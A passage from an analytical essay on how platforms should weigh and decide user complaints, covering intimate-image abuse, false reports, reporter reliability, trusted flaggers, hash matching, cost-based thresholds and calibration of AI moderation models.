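The Board thinks that, in practice, people who aren't public figures can rely only on the last of these, because the press seldom covers them and a police report requires a separate complaint and an officer willing to act on it. The matching name is also a crude test, since it could fail a victim whose account uses a nickname, and an attacker can open an account under any name.

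Meta told the Board that, except for trusted partners, it doesn't rely at scale on reports from other people who claim to act for the person depicted, because it can't reliably check whether they have permission or are telling the truth. Its worry about removing consensual images applies here too. The concern is reasonable, since a hostile relative or ex-partner could easily pose as a worried friend.

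But Meta went further in the Instagram case and treated the woman's silence as a reason to think she might not be real. Silence is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues cite research in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment didn't report it. If victims of intimate image abuse failed to report at the same rate, and people who consented never reported, silence would lower a 50% estimated probability of abuse only to about 32%. Silence is even weaker evidence when the person has no account and may never have seen the post.

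The Board's remedy is "connected accounts." A user would name trusted friends or relatives in advance, who could then report intimate images on the user's behalf. This answers Meta's question about permission, because the user has already given it. The platform would still have to check that the user is the person in the image. The platform should also let users withdraw permission quickly, because a trusted partner can later become an abuser.

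Connected accounts would probably not have helped the woman in the video, who had left Instagram. Some Board members would therefore let anyone with a Meta account report on behalf of a person they recognise who doesn't have one. That would cover her case, but it would again allow reports from unverified users, which Meta worries about.

*Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes bystanders who report serious abuse without the victim's knowledge and without any authority to act for them. A platform could use these reports as a reason to have a person look at the post or, if it can reach the person depicted, to ask them about it, without removing anything on the bystander's word alone.

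*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* suggests exploring carefully designed facial recognition tools, which could find images that a victim doesn't know about. The Board considered and rejected such tools because of the risks to privacy and the greater harm to marginalised groups. A system that searches every upload for a victim's face also has to scan many other people's faces.

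### False complaints and the people who file them

Most invalid complaints can be explained without bad intent, since a reporter may misread a rule or dislike a post. Deliberately false complaints are a separate problem because the people who file them adapt to whatever the platform checks.

One way to make false complaints look genuine is to send many at once. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver's *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where fans openly organised reports against posts that criticised their favourite celebrities. This works on any system that treats the number of reports as a measure of how likely a post is to have broken a rule. Suppose a post has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and people are ten times as likely to report a violating post as a permitted one. One report raises the chance to about 9%, two raise it to 50% and five raise it to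 99.9%. That calculation assumes that the five people decided independently. If they all came from the same group chat, their reports carry about as much information as one, and the chance is still 9% at most.

A platform can look for signs of coordination, such as identical wording or a burst of reports from accounts that follow one another. But an alarming post can attract many honest reports within minutes. Discounting the duplicates is safer than dismissing all the reports, because at least one report still counts.

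Copyright law offers another way to get a post removed, because a notice can succeed without any argument about whether the post is true. In 2003 the voting-machine company Diebold sent copyright notices to internet providers over leaked emails in which its staff discussed flaws in the machines. A US federal court found in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company agreed to pay $125,000. Its false claim was that publishing the emails broke the law. Checking the sender's identity would not have exposed this, because Diebold was who it said it was and its staff had written the emails.

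Attackers also report their victims. The 2015 Twitter study looked at a project by the advocacy group Women, Action & the Media to collect harassment reports. It describes the "false flagger," who uses the complexity of harassment rules to silence another account. A harasser might provoke someone for days and then report a single angry reply, so that the form lists the victim as the poster of the reported content.

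The usual cost ratio assumes that the reporter is the one in danger, which is wrong when the reported person is really the target of harassment. In the earlier example, wrongly removing a permitted photo counted as 10 points of harm to its owner over ten days. Removing a harassment target's post also silences someone who needs to warn others or ask for help, and it rewards the attacker. The platform should check for a history between the two accounts before it applies the usual ratio, especially for harassment complaints.

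Checking the messages around a reported one can expose things the reporter wanted to keep private, and Wang and colleagues note that many platforms already collect those messages. If the reporter alone decides what to share, a dishonest one can leave out the provocation. Asking the accused person for their side would help, but the accused may then work out who complained and retaliate. In Shim and Jhaver's *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 survey respondents asked for measures against abusive reports, and some stressed that reporters' identities should stay hidden.

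Evidence on how often people file malicious complaints is old and limited. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of reports each Yahoo Answers user had filed with the number that human inspectors had upheld. The two were strongly correlated, and the study concluded that users generally weren't exploiting the system. But this doesn't prove that most reports were valid, because the correlation would have been perfect even if every user had been right exactly half the time. The study also covers a question-and-answer site, where people had less to gain from silencing someone than they do on a large social network.

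### Scoring a reporter's reliability

A natural defence is to trust people according to their record. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) gives each user two accuracy rates: how often they flag the false news they review, and how often they leave true news alone. Both are necessary because a person who flags everything will catch every false story, but their flags won't help the platform tell false stories from true ones.

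The same method works for complaints. Suppose a post has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, or odds of 1:9. A careful reporter flags 60% of the violating posts they review and 2% of the permitted ones. Their flag is 30 times as likely on a violating post as on a permitted one, so it raises the odds to 30:9, or a chance of about 77%. A careless reporter also flags 60% of violating posts but 30% of permitted ones. Their flag only doubles the odds to 2:9, or a chance of about 18%.

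Platforms rarely know which posts someone reviewed and chose not to report. A simpler score uses only the outcomes of past reports. The platform treats every newcomer as if they had already filed ten reports and moderators had upheld three, which is close to TikTok's 29%. It then updates the score after each report:

Estimated reliability = (3 + reports upheld) ÷ (10 + reports filed)

| Reporter's actual record | Calculation | Estimated chance that the next report is valid |
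|---|---|---|
| 20 filed, 18 upheld | 21 ÷ 30 | 70% |
| None filed | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| 20 filed, 2 upheld | 5 ÷ 30 | 17% |

The ten imaginary reports stop the score from jumping to 0% or 100% after a single outcome. They also put first-time reporters at a disadvantage. If the platform sends only complaints above 50% to a reviewer, a newcomer needs five upheld reports in a row to qualify. Many victims of intimate-image abuse will be reporting for the first time, and they can't build a record in advance.

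Evidence from the content can make up for a reporter's missing record more for some harms than for others. Suppose a reported advertisement has features ten times as common in valid scam complaints as in invalid ones. The odds that a newcomer's complaint is valid rise from 3:7 to 30:7, or from 30% to about 81%. An intimate image usually has no such features, because consensual and non-consensual images look alike, so the newcomer's complaint stays at 30%. A reliability score therefore hurts new reporters most in the cases where the platform most needs their word.

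An attacker can easily build up a score. Twenty correct reports of obvious spam bring it to 23 ÷ 30, or 77%. Even if the platform rejects every false report the attacker then files, it takes 16 of them to bring the score down to 50%. Each false report the platform grants raises the score. Someone who has ruined one account's score can open a new account and start at 30%, which is better than the 17% of a known nuisance. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two people of using at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses.

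The score also measures agreement with the platform rather than accuracy. Meta's experts thought the Instagram video broke no rule, so such a score would have counted the friend's complaint as a mistake until the Oversight Board overruled them. People who often report abuse that the platform misunderstands, perhaps because the abuse is in a language its software handles badly, would gradually lose credibility.

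To reduce the damage, a platform can score reporters separately for each kind of harm, so that a record of reporting spam doesn't add trust in harassment cases. It can update scores only after a person has reviewed the complaint, and correct them after an appeal. It can also use a good record to move a complaint up the queue, but never reject a complaint because the reporter lacks one. A patient attacker could still build a good record to gain priority, but a reviewer would see the false complaint before the platform acted against the poster.

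### Trusted flaggers

The Digital Services Act lets national regulators, rather than platforms, judge whether some reporters are reliable. They can accredit an organisation as a "trusted flagger" for a particular kind of illegal content if it has the expertise, is independent of platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must then deal with its notices first, though they don't have to agree with them. Regulators can suspend or withdraw the status if the notices are poor.

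Accreditation helps first-time victims, who have no track record, because they can take a case to an organisation that has one. But it takes that organisation a lot of work. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One said the application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. The interviewees' workload had grown without an increase in resources.

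Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal. According to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026), the overall removal rate was 97%, but only 64% for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). If both rates cover the same notices, NCII made up at most about a tenth of them, because a larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 97%. The overall rate therefore obscures the low removal rate for NCII, a category where delay does some of the worst harm.

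The published summary doesn't explain the gap. Consent may be hard to prove, even for an expert. Some of the images may also have been on hosting services that aren't online platforms and so have no duty to give trusted flaggers priority. Point de Contact wants the law to extend that duty to these services, and wants companies to search for NCII themselves.

Other organisations' figures show how much a removal rate depends on who reports the content and what kind of content it is. e-Enfance reported content harmful to minors and young adults as a trusted flagger. HateAid tested the ordinary legal route with 301 items its lawyers had checked, mostly hate speech, insults and banned symbols.

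| Platform | Removed after notices from e-Enfance, 2025 | Removed after reports or complaints from HateAid, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 83% | 46% |
| Instagram | 55.5% | 40% |
| YouTube | 34.5% | 28% |
| Facebook | 30% | 44% |
| X | 23% | about 74% (2024–2025) |

X is last in one column and first in the other. The samples are small (e-Enfance sent X only 65 notices), and HateAid warns that its results aren't representative. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that a platform can be strict about one harm and lax about another, so a single removal rate is a poor guide to either. Not every refusal is a false denial, since a flagger's lawyers can also be wrong.

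A comparison within one country suggests that trusted status helps. In tests by the Slovak organisation digiQ, described in INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal hate speech that digiQ reported through channels for experts. When digiQ used the ordinary route, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a notice. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up, so a fast answer can still be a false denial.

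Giving trusted flaggers' notices priority also makes other people's complaints wait longer. Sekwenz and colleagues summarise legal scholars' concern that the system encourages excessive removal, particularly when the flagger is a public authority, which can use a platform to suppress speech it couldn't easily ban itself. A trusted flagger's mistake may also get less scrutiny than a stranger's. Regular checks on a sample of granted notices would show whether flaggers still deserve that trust.

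### Hash matching and repeated mistakes

After a platform removes an image, other people may upload it again. Hash matching saves the victim from reporting every copy. Software turns each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images the platform has already banned. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, but a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses the image, so the software treats similar hashes as matches. Looser matching catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

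The TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove copies covers only known identical ones. The FTC encourages platforms to go further by blocking new uploads and sharing hashes, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors and StopNCII.org for images of adults. StopNCII computes the hash on the victim's device, so the image never leaves it. Victims therefore don't have to show the picture to a stranger, which is one of the most distressing parts of a complaint.

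When a platform bans an image by mistake, automated matching repeats the mistake on every copy it finds. In a 2022 case, the Oversight Board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to a bank of banned images. Software then removed copies from many accounts. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

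By the earlier figures, one wrongly removed photo counts for 10 points. If a hash removes 400 copies, the total is 4,000 points, more than 13 times the points for the false denial in that example. Sharing the hash with other companies multiplies the total again. False denials can spread too. If a platform stores the hashes of images it has cleared and uses them to close later complaints, one reviewer's false denial will lead it to reject every victim who later reports that image.

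Consent makes matching harder still, because a person can consent to one posting of an image and not to another. A performer may sell an image on her own page and object when someone else posts it to humiliate her. A hash of the image she reported would match both posts, and an automatic ban could remove the one she chose to publish. A platform can exempt her account only if it knows which account is hers.

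A platform should check an image separately before adding it to a hash bank, even if it has already decided to remove a post containing that image. It should also record which complaint led to each hash. If a reviewer reverses the removal decision, the platform can then delete the hash, restore every post removed because of it, and notify each company that received it.

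## Turning costs into a decision threshold

A platform can act on a cost ratio once it knows how likely a complaint is to be valid. Call that probability p. Denying the complaint does harm only if it is valid, so the expected cost of denial is p × C(false denial). Granting it does harm only if it is invalid, so the expected cost of granting is (1 − p) × C(false approval). The platform should grant the complaint when denial has the higher expected cost:

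p × C(false denial) > (1 − p) × C(false approval)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

Threshold = C(false approval) ÷ [C(false approval) + C(false denial)]

This is the same as 1 ÷ (1 + cost ratio). If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.50. If a false denial costs ten times as much as a false approval, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The earlier intimate-image example had a cost ratio of 30, so its threshold is about 0.03.

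*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for any decision with two unequal errors. In one of its examples, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost far more than annoying a customer. By the same reasoning, a platform can be right to hide a post that probably broke no rule.

Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. He found this mistake in a published set of loan data, which set the cost of refusing a loan at zero if the applicant would have defaulted and one unit if the applicant would have repaid. In both cases the bank keeps its money, so the two costs should be equal. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted the harm a victim suffered before complaining as part of the cost of a false denial. Granting the complaint can't undo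 that harm, so the harm shouldn't affect the decision.

### A queue of 10,000 complaints

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints, of which 3,000 are valid (a base rate of 30%). Its software gives each complaint one of six scores. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 15% of the complaints that score 0.15 are valid.

| Score | Complaints | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,000 | 60 | 2,940 |
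| 0.04 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| 0.15 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| 0.40 | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| 0.65 | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 |

The next table shows the number of errors under three policies. Each false approval costs one unit, so at a cost ratio of 1:1 the total cost equals the number of errors.

| Policy | Complaints granted | False approvals | False denials | Total cost at 1:1 | Total cost at 10:1 |
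|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.50 | 2,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| Threshold of 0.09 | 6,000 | 3,100 | 100 | 3,200 | 4,100 |
| Grant everything | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.09 prevents 900 false denials but adds 2,600 false approvals, so the share of correct decisions falls from 85% to 68%. If a false denial is ten times as bad as a false approval, the total harm from errors still falls by more than half. At that ratio, even granting every complaint unread does less harm than using a threshold of 0.50, the default for much classification software.

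### Most complaints near the line are invalid

With a threshold of 0.09, the platform grants all 2,000 complaints that scored 0.15, although 1,700 of them are invalid. Of the complaints that score at the threshold, ten in every eleven are invalid. A poster could fairly object that the platform took down a post it believed was probably permitted.

In the example, granting those 2,000 complaints still reduces harm, because it does 1,700 units of harm to posters and spares victims 300 × 10 = 3,000. A critic who insists that most complaints at the threshold should be valid is asking for it to be set at 0.50, which treats a false denial as no worse than a false approval. That critic disagrees with the cost ratio and should propose a better one. For the complaints that scored 0.15, denial would be right at any ratio below about 5.7. Cost estimates are rough enough to be off by that much, so the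 case for granting these complaints is fairly weak. The case for granting those that scored 0.40 is much stronger, because it holds at any ratio above 1.5.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how people will react to a low threshold. Once they learn that weak complaints succeed, they may file more false ones. If 1,300 extra false complaints arrived and scored 0.15, only one in eleven complaints with that score would be valid, and the platform would gain nothing by granting them. Its software would keep scoring them at 0.15 until someone checked how many were valid.

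Very low thresholds are more exposed to this. The illustrative ratio of 80 for hiding an intimate image for a day gives a threshold of about 0.012, which is below every score in the example, so the platform would hide every post reported for that harm. A platform with a low threshold therefore needs to keep checking how many of the lowest-scoring complaints it granted were valid, and it should use such thresholds only for steps it can reverse. It can also have a person decide doubtful complaints.

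### What a 95% threshold implies

On 6 November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud, and it charged likely scammers below that threshold more for ads. The threshold applied to the software's assessment of advertisers, not to complaints from users.

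Under the formula, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a false approval costs 19 times as much as a false denial (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If the scores were calibrated, Meta was treating a false ban as 19 times worse than a missed fraudster. In the earlier table of illustrative ratios, a missed fraudster is five times worse than a false ban, which gives a threshold of about 0.17. To defend the 95% threshold on social grounds, someone would have to argue that an honest business loses 19 times as much from a ban as all of a typical fraudster's later victims lose together.

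The higher prices weaken this conclusion a little, because Meta's alternative to a ban was a penalty rather than no action. If the penalty prevented half the harm a fraudster would do, the threshold would imply that a false ban was about 9.5 times worse than leaving a fraudster alone. The implied ratio was probably higher for big customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

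Meta's own costs may explain part of the gap. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers reportedly could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Bans on real scammers counted toward this limit, as mistaken bans did, so even a correct ban was treated as a loss. Elkan showed that if acting correctly costs at least as much as failing to act, the lowest-cost policy is never to act, however certain the software is. According to one of the Meta documents, the legally riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. On those figures alone, Meta had no financial reason to ban the advertisers behind these ads.

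Meta did ban advertisers, so it must have weighed other factors too. Its spokesman said the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that users and legitimate advertisers don't want such ads.

According to the same article, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. This figure can't be used to calculate a threshold, because ignored reports may never receive a score, but it shows how large the share of false denials can become in a single category.

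### When a score is not a probability

The formula works only if p is a real probability, and many models produce scores that are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 18% of the complaints a model scores at 0.01 are actually valid. A platform with a threshold of 0.09 would deny every complaint with that score, although it should grant them because 0.18 is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, the error wouldn't change the decision, because 0.01 and 0.18 both lead to denial. Low thresholds therefore depend on low scores being accurate, and a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are.

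Temperature scaling corrects this kind of overconfidence with a single number, the temperature. Engineers convert each score to odds, take the logarithm, divide it by the temperature, and convert the result back into a probability. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. With a temperature of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.82, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.18, and a score of 0.50 stays the same.

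Temperature scaling changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.50, because it moves no score across 0.50, but it changes many at 0.09. With a temperature of 3, a true probability of 0.09 corresponds to an original score of about 0.001. A platform that applied the 0.09 threshold to the original scores would wrongly deny every complaint that scored between 0.001 and 0.09.

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that leans to one side, for example by scoring most permitted posts above 0.50. Platt scaling, an older method, can shift all the scores up or down as well as make them less extreme.

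A platform with one fixed threshold doesn't need perfect scores everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make this point about medical software in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A wrong score does no damage if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. So a platform with a ratio of 10:1 should concentrate its checks on complaints that score around 0.09. If the base rate varies, it needs reliable scores across a wider range. Calibration alone isn't enough, since software that gave all 10,000 complaints in the example a score of 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell them apart.

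### How AI moderators err in tests

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested both the direction of models' errors and the calibration of their scores. It pooled about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks. Each model had to flag an item or leave it alone. Some models erred in opposite directions, with Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagging 85% of the harmless items and OLMo-2-7B missing 54% of the harmful ones.

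Hu combines the two error rates with the base rate and the cost ratio to compare models. The table applies his method to a queue in which 30% of complaints are valid. The last two columns show the cost per 100 complaints, measured in false approvals.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 62 | 82 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 23 | 169 |
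| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 21 | 42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 13 | 65 |
| No model, grant everything | 100% | 0% | 70 | 70 |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini is the best of the four if both kinds of error are weighted equally, but Gemma-2-9B is better when misses count ten times as much as false alarms, because it misses less. At that 10:1 ratio, OLMo-2-7B's errors do far more harm than granting every complaint would. These figures use each model's default decisions, so a lower threshold might improve results for models that miss too much.

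Hu calibrated the scores of six general-purpose models, all of which had been overconfident. He measured this with the calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they cut the calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of the original. Llama's error fell from 37 percentage points to 12, which is still too large for anyone to trust a threshold of 0.09.

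The wording of the question mattered too. Models answered by choosing a letter, and Hu repeated some tests with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. The swap reversed the direction of error in four of 12 tests. On one benchmark, OLMo went from missing 80% of the violations to wrongly flagging 73% of the permitted items. A platform should therefore recalibrate its scores whenever it changes the prompt.

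The five models in Hu's main ranking are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. He included the newer gpt-5.4-mini only for reference. OpenAI hides the probabilities behind the model's answers, so he could not measure its calibration in the same way. A platform that relies on such a model cannot see these probabilities either. It can ask the model to state its confidence from 1 to 10, but that scale is too coarse to separate a 9% chance from a 4% one.

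Newer studies suggest that more accurate models don't necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two specialised safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the most accurate it tested but had less reliable confidence. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, studied Jev, a model that reads a platform's written rules and returns a probability directly. Its confidence helped identify doubtful decisions on several datasets but wasn't consistently calibrated.

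Models that reason before they answer can be especially hard to tune. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined one whose scores were almost all 0 or 1, with only 0.2% in between. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.09 would change almost none of its decisions, so the platform's cost ratio would have almost no effect on them. Na's own model, which answers without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature parameter reduced the error to 1.5%.

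*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when false alarms had to stay very rare. Reasoning improved the safety classifier's overall accuracy. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items, the classifier caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without it. In one case, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered most of the benefits of each. Na and Chegini's team tested material from conversations with AI systems, so the size of the effect may differ for complaints.

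### Correcting for a different base rate

A model trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid complaints will give scores that are too high for a queue in which only 30% are valid. Elkan provides a correction, which is simplest in odds:

New odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

A score of 0.20 means odds of 1:4. Changing the base rate from 50% (odds of 1:1) to 30% (odds of 3:7) multiplies those odds by 3/7, which gives 3:28, or a probability of about 10%. Without this correction, a platform that meant to grant complaints with at least a 9% chance of being valid would grant some with a chance of only 4%, as if the cost ratio were about 23 instead of 10.

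Correcting a classifier's scores for the true share of valid complaints can increase harm if the platform leaves its threshold at 0.50. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) describes a simulation with 8,000 cases of one kind and 2,000 of another, in which a classifier had assumed equal numbers. The classifier always chose the more probable kind, which amounts to a threshold of 0.50. Correcting for the true shares cut its total errors from 1,588 to 1,118, but errors on the rarer kind rose from 319 to 756 because choosing that kind now required stronger evidence. If the rarer cases were valid complaints, and each false denial cost 10 and each false approval cost 1, the total cost would rise from 4,459 to 7,922. A platform therefore has to set its threshold from costs as well as correct its scores.

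Elkan's formula assumes that only the share of valid cases changes, and that valid and invalid cases each look the same as before. A test on real posts suggests this assumption often fails. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and compared several models' decisions with their own. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.5 on three groups of 1,000 posts. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

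| Group of posts | Share that broke a rule | Share of Gemini's flags that were correct | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 55% | about 1.5% |
| Posts similar to moderated ones | 34.6% | 80% | about 12% |
| Posts Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 88% | about 68% |

If the groups differed only in base rate, the false-alarm rate would be the same in every row. Combining Gemini's error rates on random posts with the last group's base rate would lead us to expect more than 99% of its flags in that group to be correct, but only 88% were. Bluesky's own moderation had already misjudged the permitted posts in that group, so they were probably harder to tell from violations than ordinary posts are. The exact rates are uncertain because the random sample contained only 27 violations and the last group only about 163 permitted posts.

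Complaint queues probably resemble the last two groups more than the first, since someone has already found each post objectionable. A platform should therefore calibrate its software on complaints that people have checked, rather than calibrate it on random posts and then apply a correction. The formula is more useful when the share of valid complaints in a queue changes but the complaints themselves look much the same.

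### Separate thresholds for each harm, action and language

The illustrative cost ratios from the earlier table give very different thresholds.

| Harm alleged | Hide the post for a day | Ban the account | Report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Threats of violence | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Insults | 0.67 | 0.98 | Not used |
| Scams | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
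| Alleged child exploitation | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With these thresholds, a score of 0.20 is enough to hide an alleged intimate image but not to ban the account that posted it, and it would lead to no action over an insult. A single threshold of 0.50 would leave up most of the intimate images that the platform should hide and would ban many people for insults. A company that never bans or reports anyone on a software score alone can use the last two columns to decide which cases a person should examine.

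A model can also make different errors under different rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked GPT-5.2 to judge the same public comments under separate rules. Under a rule against offensive wording, it caught 94% of violations, but only 63% of its decisions were correct, mainly because it flagged too much. Under a rule about harmful intent, 91% of its decisions were correct, but it caught only 33% of violations. These percentages are approximate because the correct answers came from another model's ratings. When people checked a sample, their majority view matched those ratings 82% of the time for wording and 84% for intent. The contrast is still large enough that a platform should check and calibrate scores separately for each rule.

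Changing the threshold can't fix some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues also looked at comments that broke either the rule about intent or a rule against harmful instructions, but not both. GPT-5.2 judged such comments correctly under both rules only 29% of the time. If a model can't tell two rules apart, the platform has to change the model.

Language can affect the threshold without changing the cost ratio. An intimate image does the same harm whatever language the complaint is in, but the same score from the software may correspond to a different probability of a violation. Suppose a score of 0.05 means a 5% chance of a violation in English and a 20% chance in a language the software handles badly. A threshold of 0.09 on the raw scores would rightly deny the English complaints but wrongly deny the others. The platform can calibrate the scores for each language and keep one cost-based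 threshold, or set a separate threshold on the raw scores in each language. *Safety-Flag* can't show how large such differences are, because its items are all in English and it doesn't report results by dialect.

Smaller languages also have fewer complaints to calibrate with. If reviewers check 100 complaints near the threshold and find nine valid, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%, so the platform might be acting on a cost ratio anywhere from 19 down to 5. To narrow that range, it would have to check a larger proportion of complaints in small languages than in English.

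## Choosing which cases people review, and in what order

With a single threshold, the software decides every complaint. A platform with human reviewers has a third option, which is to pay a person to review the complaint. Suppose each review has a fixed cost, measured in the same units as the cost of errors, and the reviewer is always right. Escalation then costs the same whether or not the complaint is valid, and the platform should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost.

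### Two cut-offs in place of one threshold

Suppose a false denial costs 10, a false approval 1 and a review 0.5. The expected costs for a complaint with probability p of being valid are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Deny | 10p |
| Grant | 1 − p |
| Escalate | 0.5 |

Denial is cheaper than review when 10p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 0.05. Granting is cheaper than review when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 0.50. The system therefore denies complaints below 0.05, grants those above 0.50 and escalates the ones in between. In general:

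Lower cut-off = cost of a review ÷ C(false denial)

Upper cut-off = 1 − [cost of a review ÷ C(false approval)]

Each cut-off depends on only one of the two errors. If false denials became twice as bad, the lower cut-off would fall to 0.025, but the upper one would stay at 0.50 because the alternative to review there is to grant the complaint, which can't produce a false denial.

Without reviewers, the threshold at these costs would be about 0.09. Review is most valuable near that point, where the best automated decision has an expected cost of 0.91 and a review saves 0.41. At a score of 0.40, a review saves only 0.10. Reviewing the complaints with the most uncertain scores, those near 0.50, saves nothing. If a review cost more than 0.91, no complaint would be worth reviewing.

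*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the idea of letting a classifier leave cases undecided, for a fixed penalty, back to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. Later research on "learning to defer" also considers how well the human expert would do, and some of it trains the classifier and the escalation rule together.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, therefore add the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors to the cost of review. If reviewers misjudge 10% of valid complaints and 10% of invalid ones, escalation costs:

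0.5 + 0.1 × [10p + (1 − p)] = 0.6 + 0.9p

This equals the cost of denying at a score of about 0.07 and the cost of granting at about 0.21, so the range of scores worth reviewing shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to 0.07–0.21.

Most of the change is at the upper end, where most complaints are valid and so most reviewer errors are false denials. If a false denial does ten times as much harm as a false approval, granting all of 1,000 complaints that score 0.65 would produce 350 false approvals, or 350 units of harm. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would wrongly deny 65 valid complaints and wrongly grant 35 invalid ones, or 685 units of harm. The reviewers would be right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for blanket approval, but would do almost twice as much harm, even before counting the time they spend.

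Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of whether review is worthwhile. Yu and colleagues show that escalation raises accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the software on the escalated cases. In their test of software that predicted when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, reviewers had to be right on more than about 93% of those cases. Reviewers of complaints could be more accurate than the software and still increase the total harm, if the errors they introduce do more harm than the ones they correct.

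The next table applies both reviewers to the earlier queue of 10,000 complaints. Without review, the total cost was 4,100 at a threshold of 0.09.

| Policy | Complaints reviewed | False denials | False approvals | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 3,100 | 0 | 4,100 |
| Perfect reviewers, 0.05–0.50 | 3,500 | 100 | 500 | 1,750 | 3,250 |
| Reviewers with 10% errors, 0.05–0.50 | 3,500 | 190 | 760 | 1,750 | 4,410 |
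| Reviewers with 10% errors, 0.07–0.21 | 2,000 | 130 | 1,570 | 1,000 | 3,870 |

A platform that set its cut-offs for perfect reviewers but employed ordinary ones would do worse than it would with none. With the right cut-offs, the same reviewers would help, though much less than perfect ones. If their error rate rose above about 22%, no complaint would be worth reviewing, whatever its score. A platform therefore needs to measure its reviewers' errors before it decides what to send them.

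### Which signal should trigger a review

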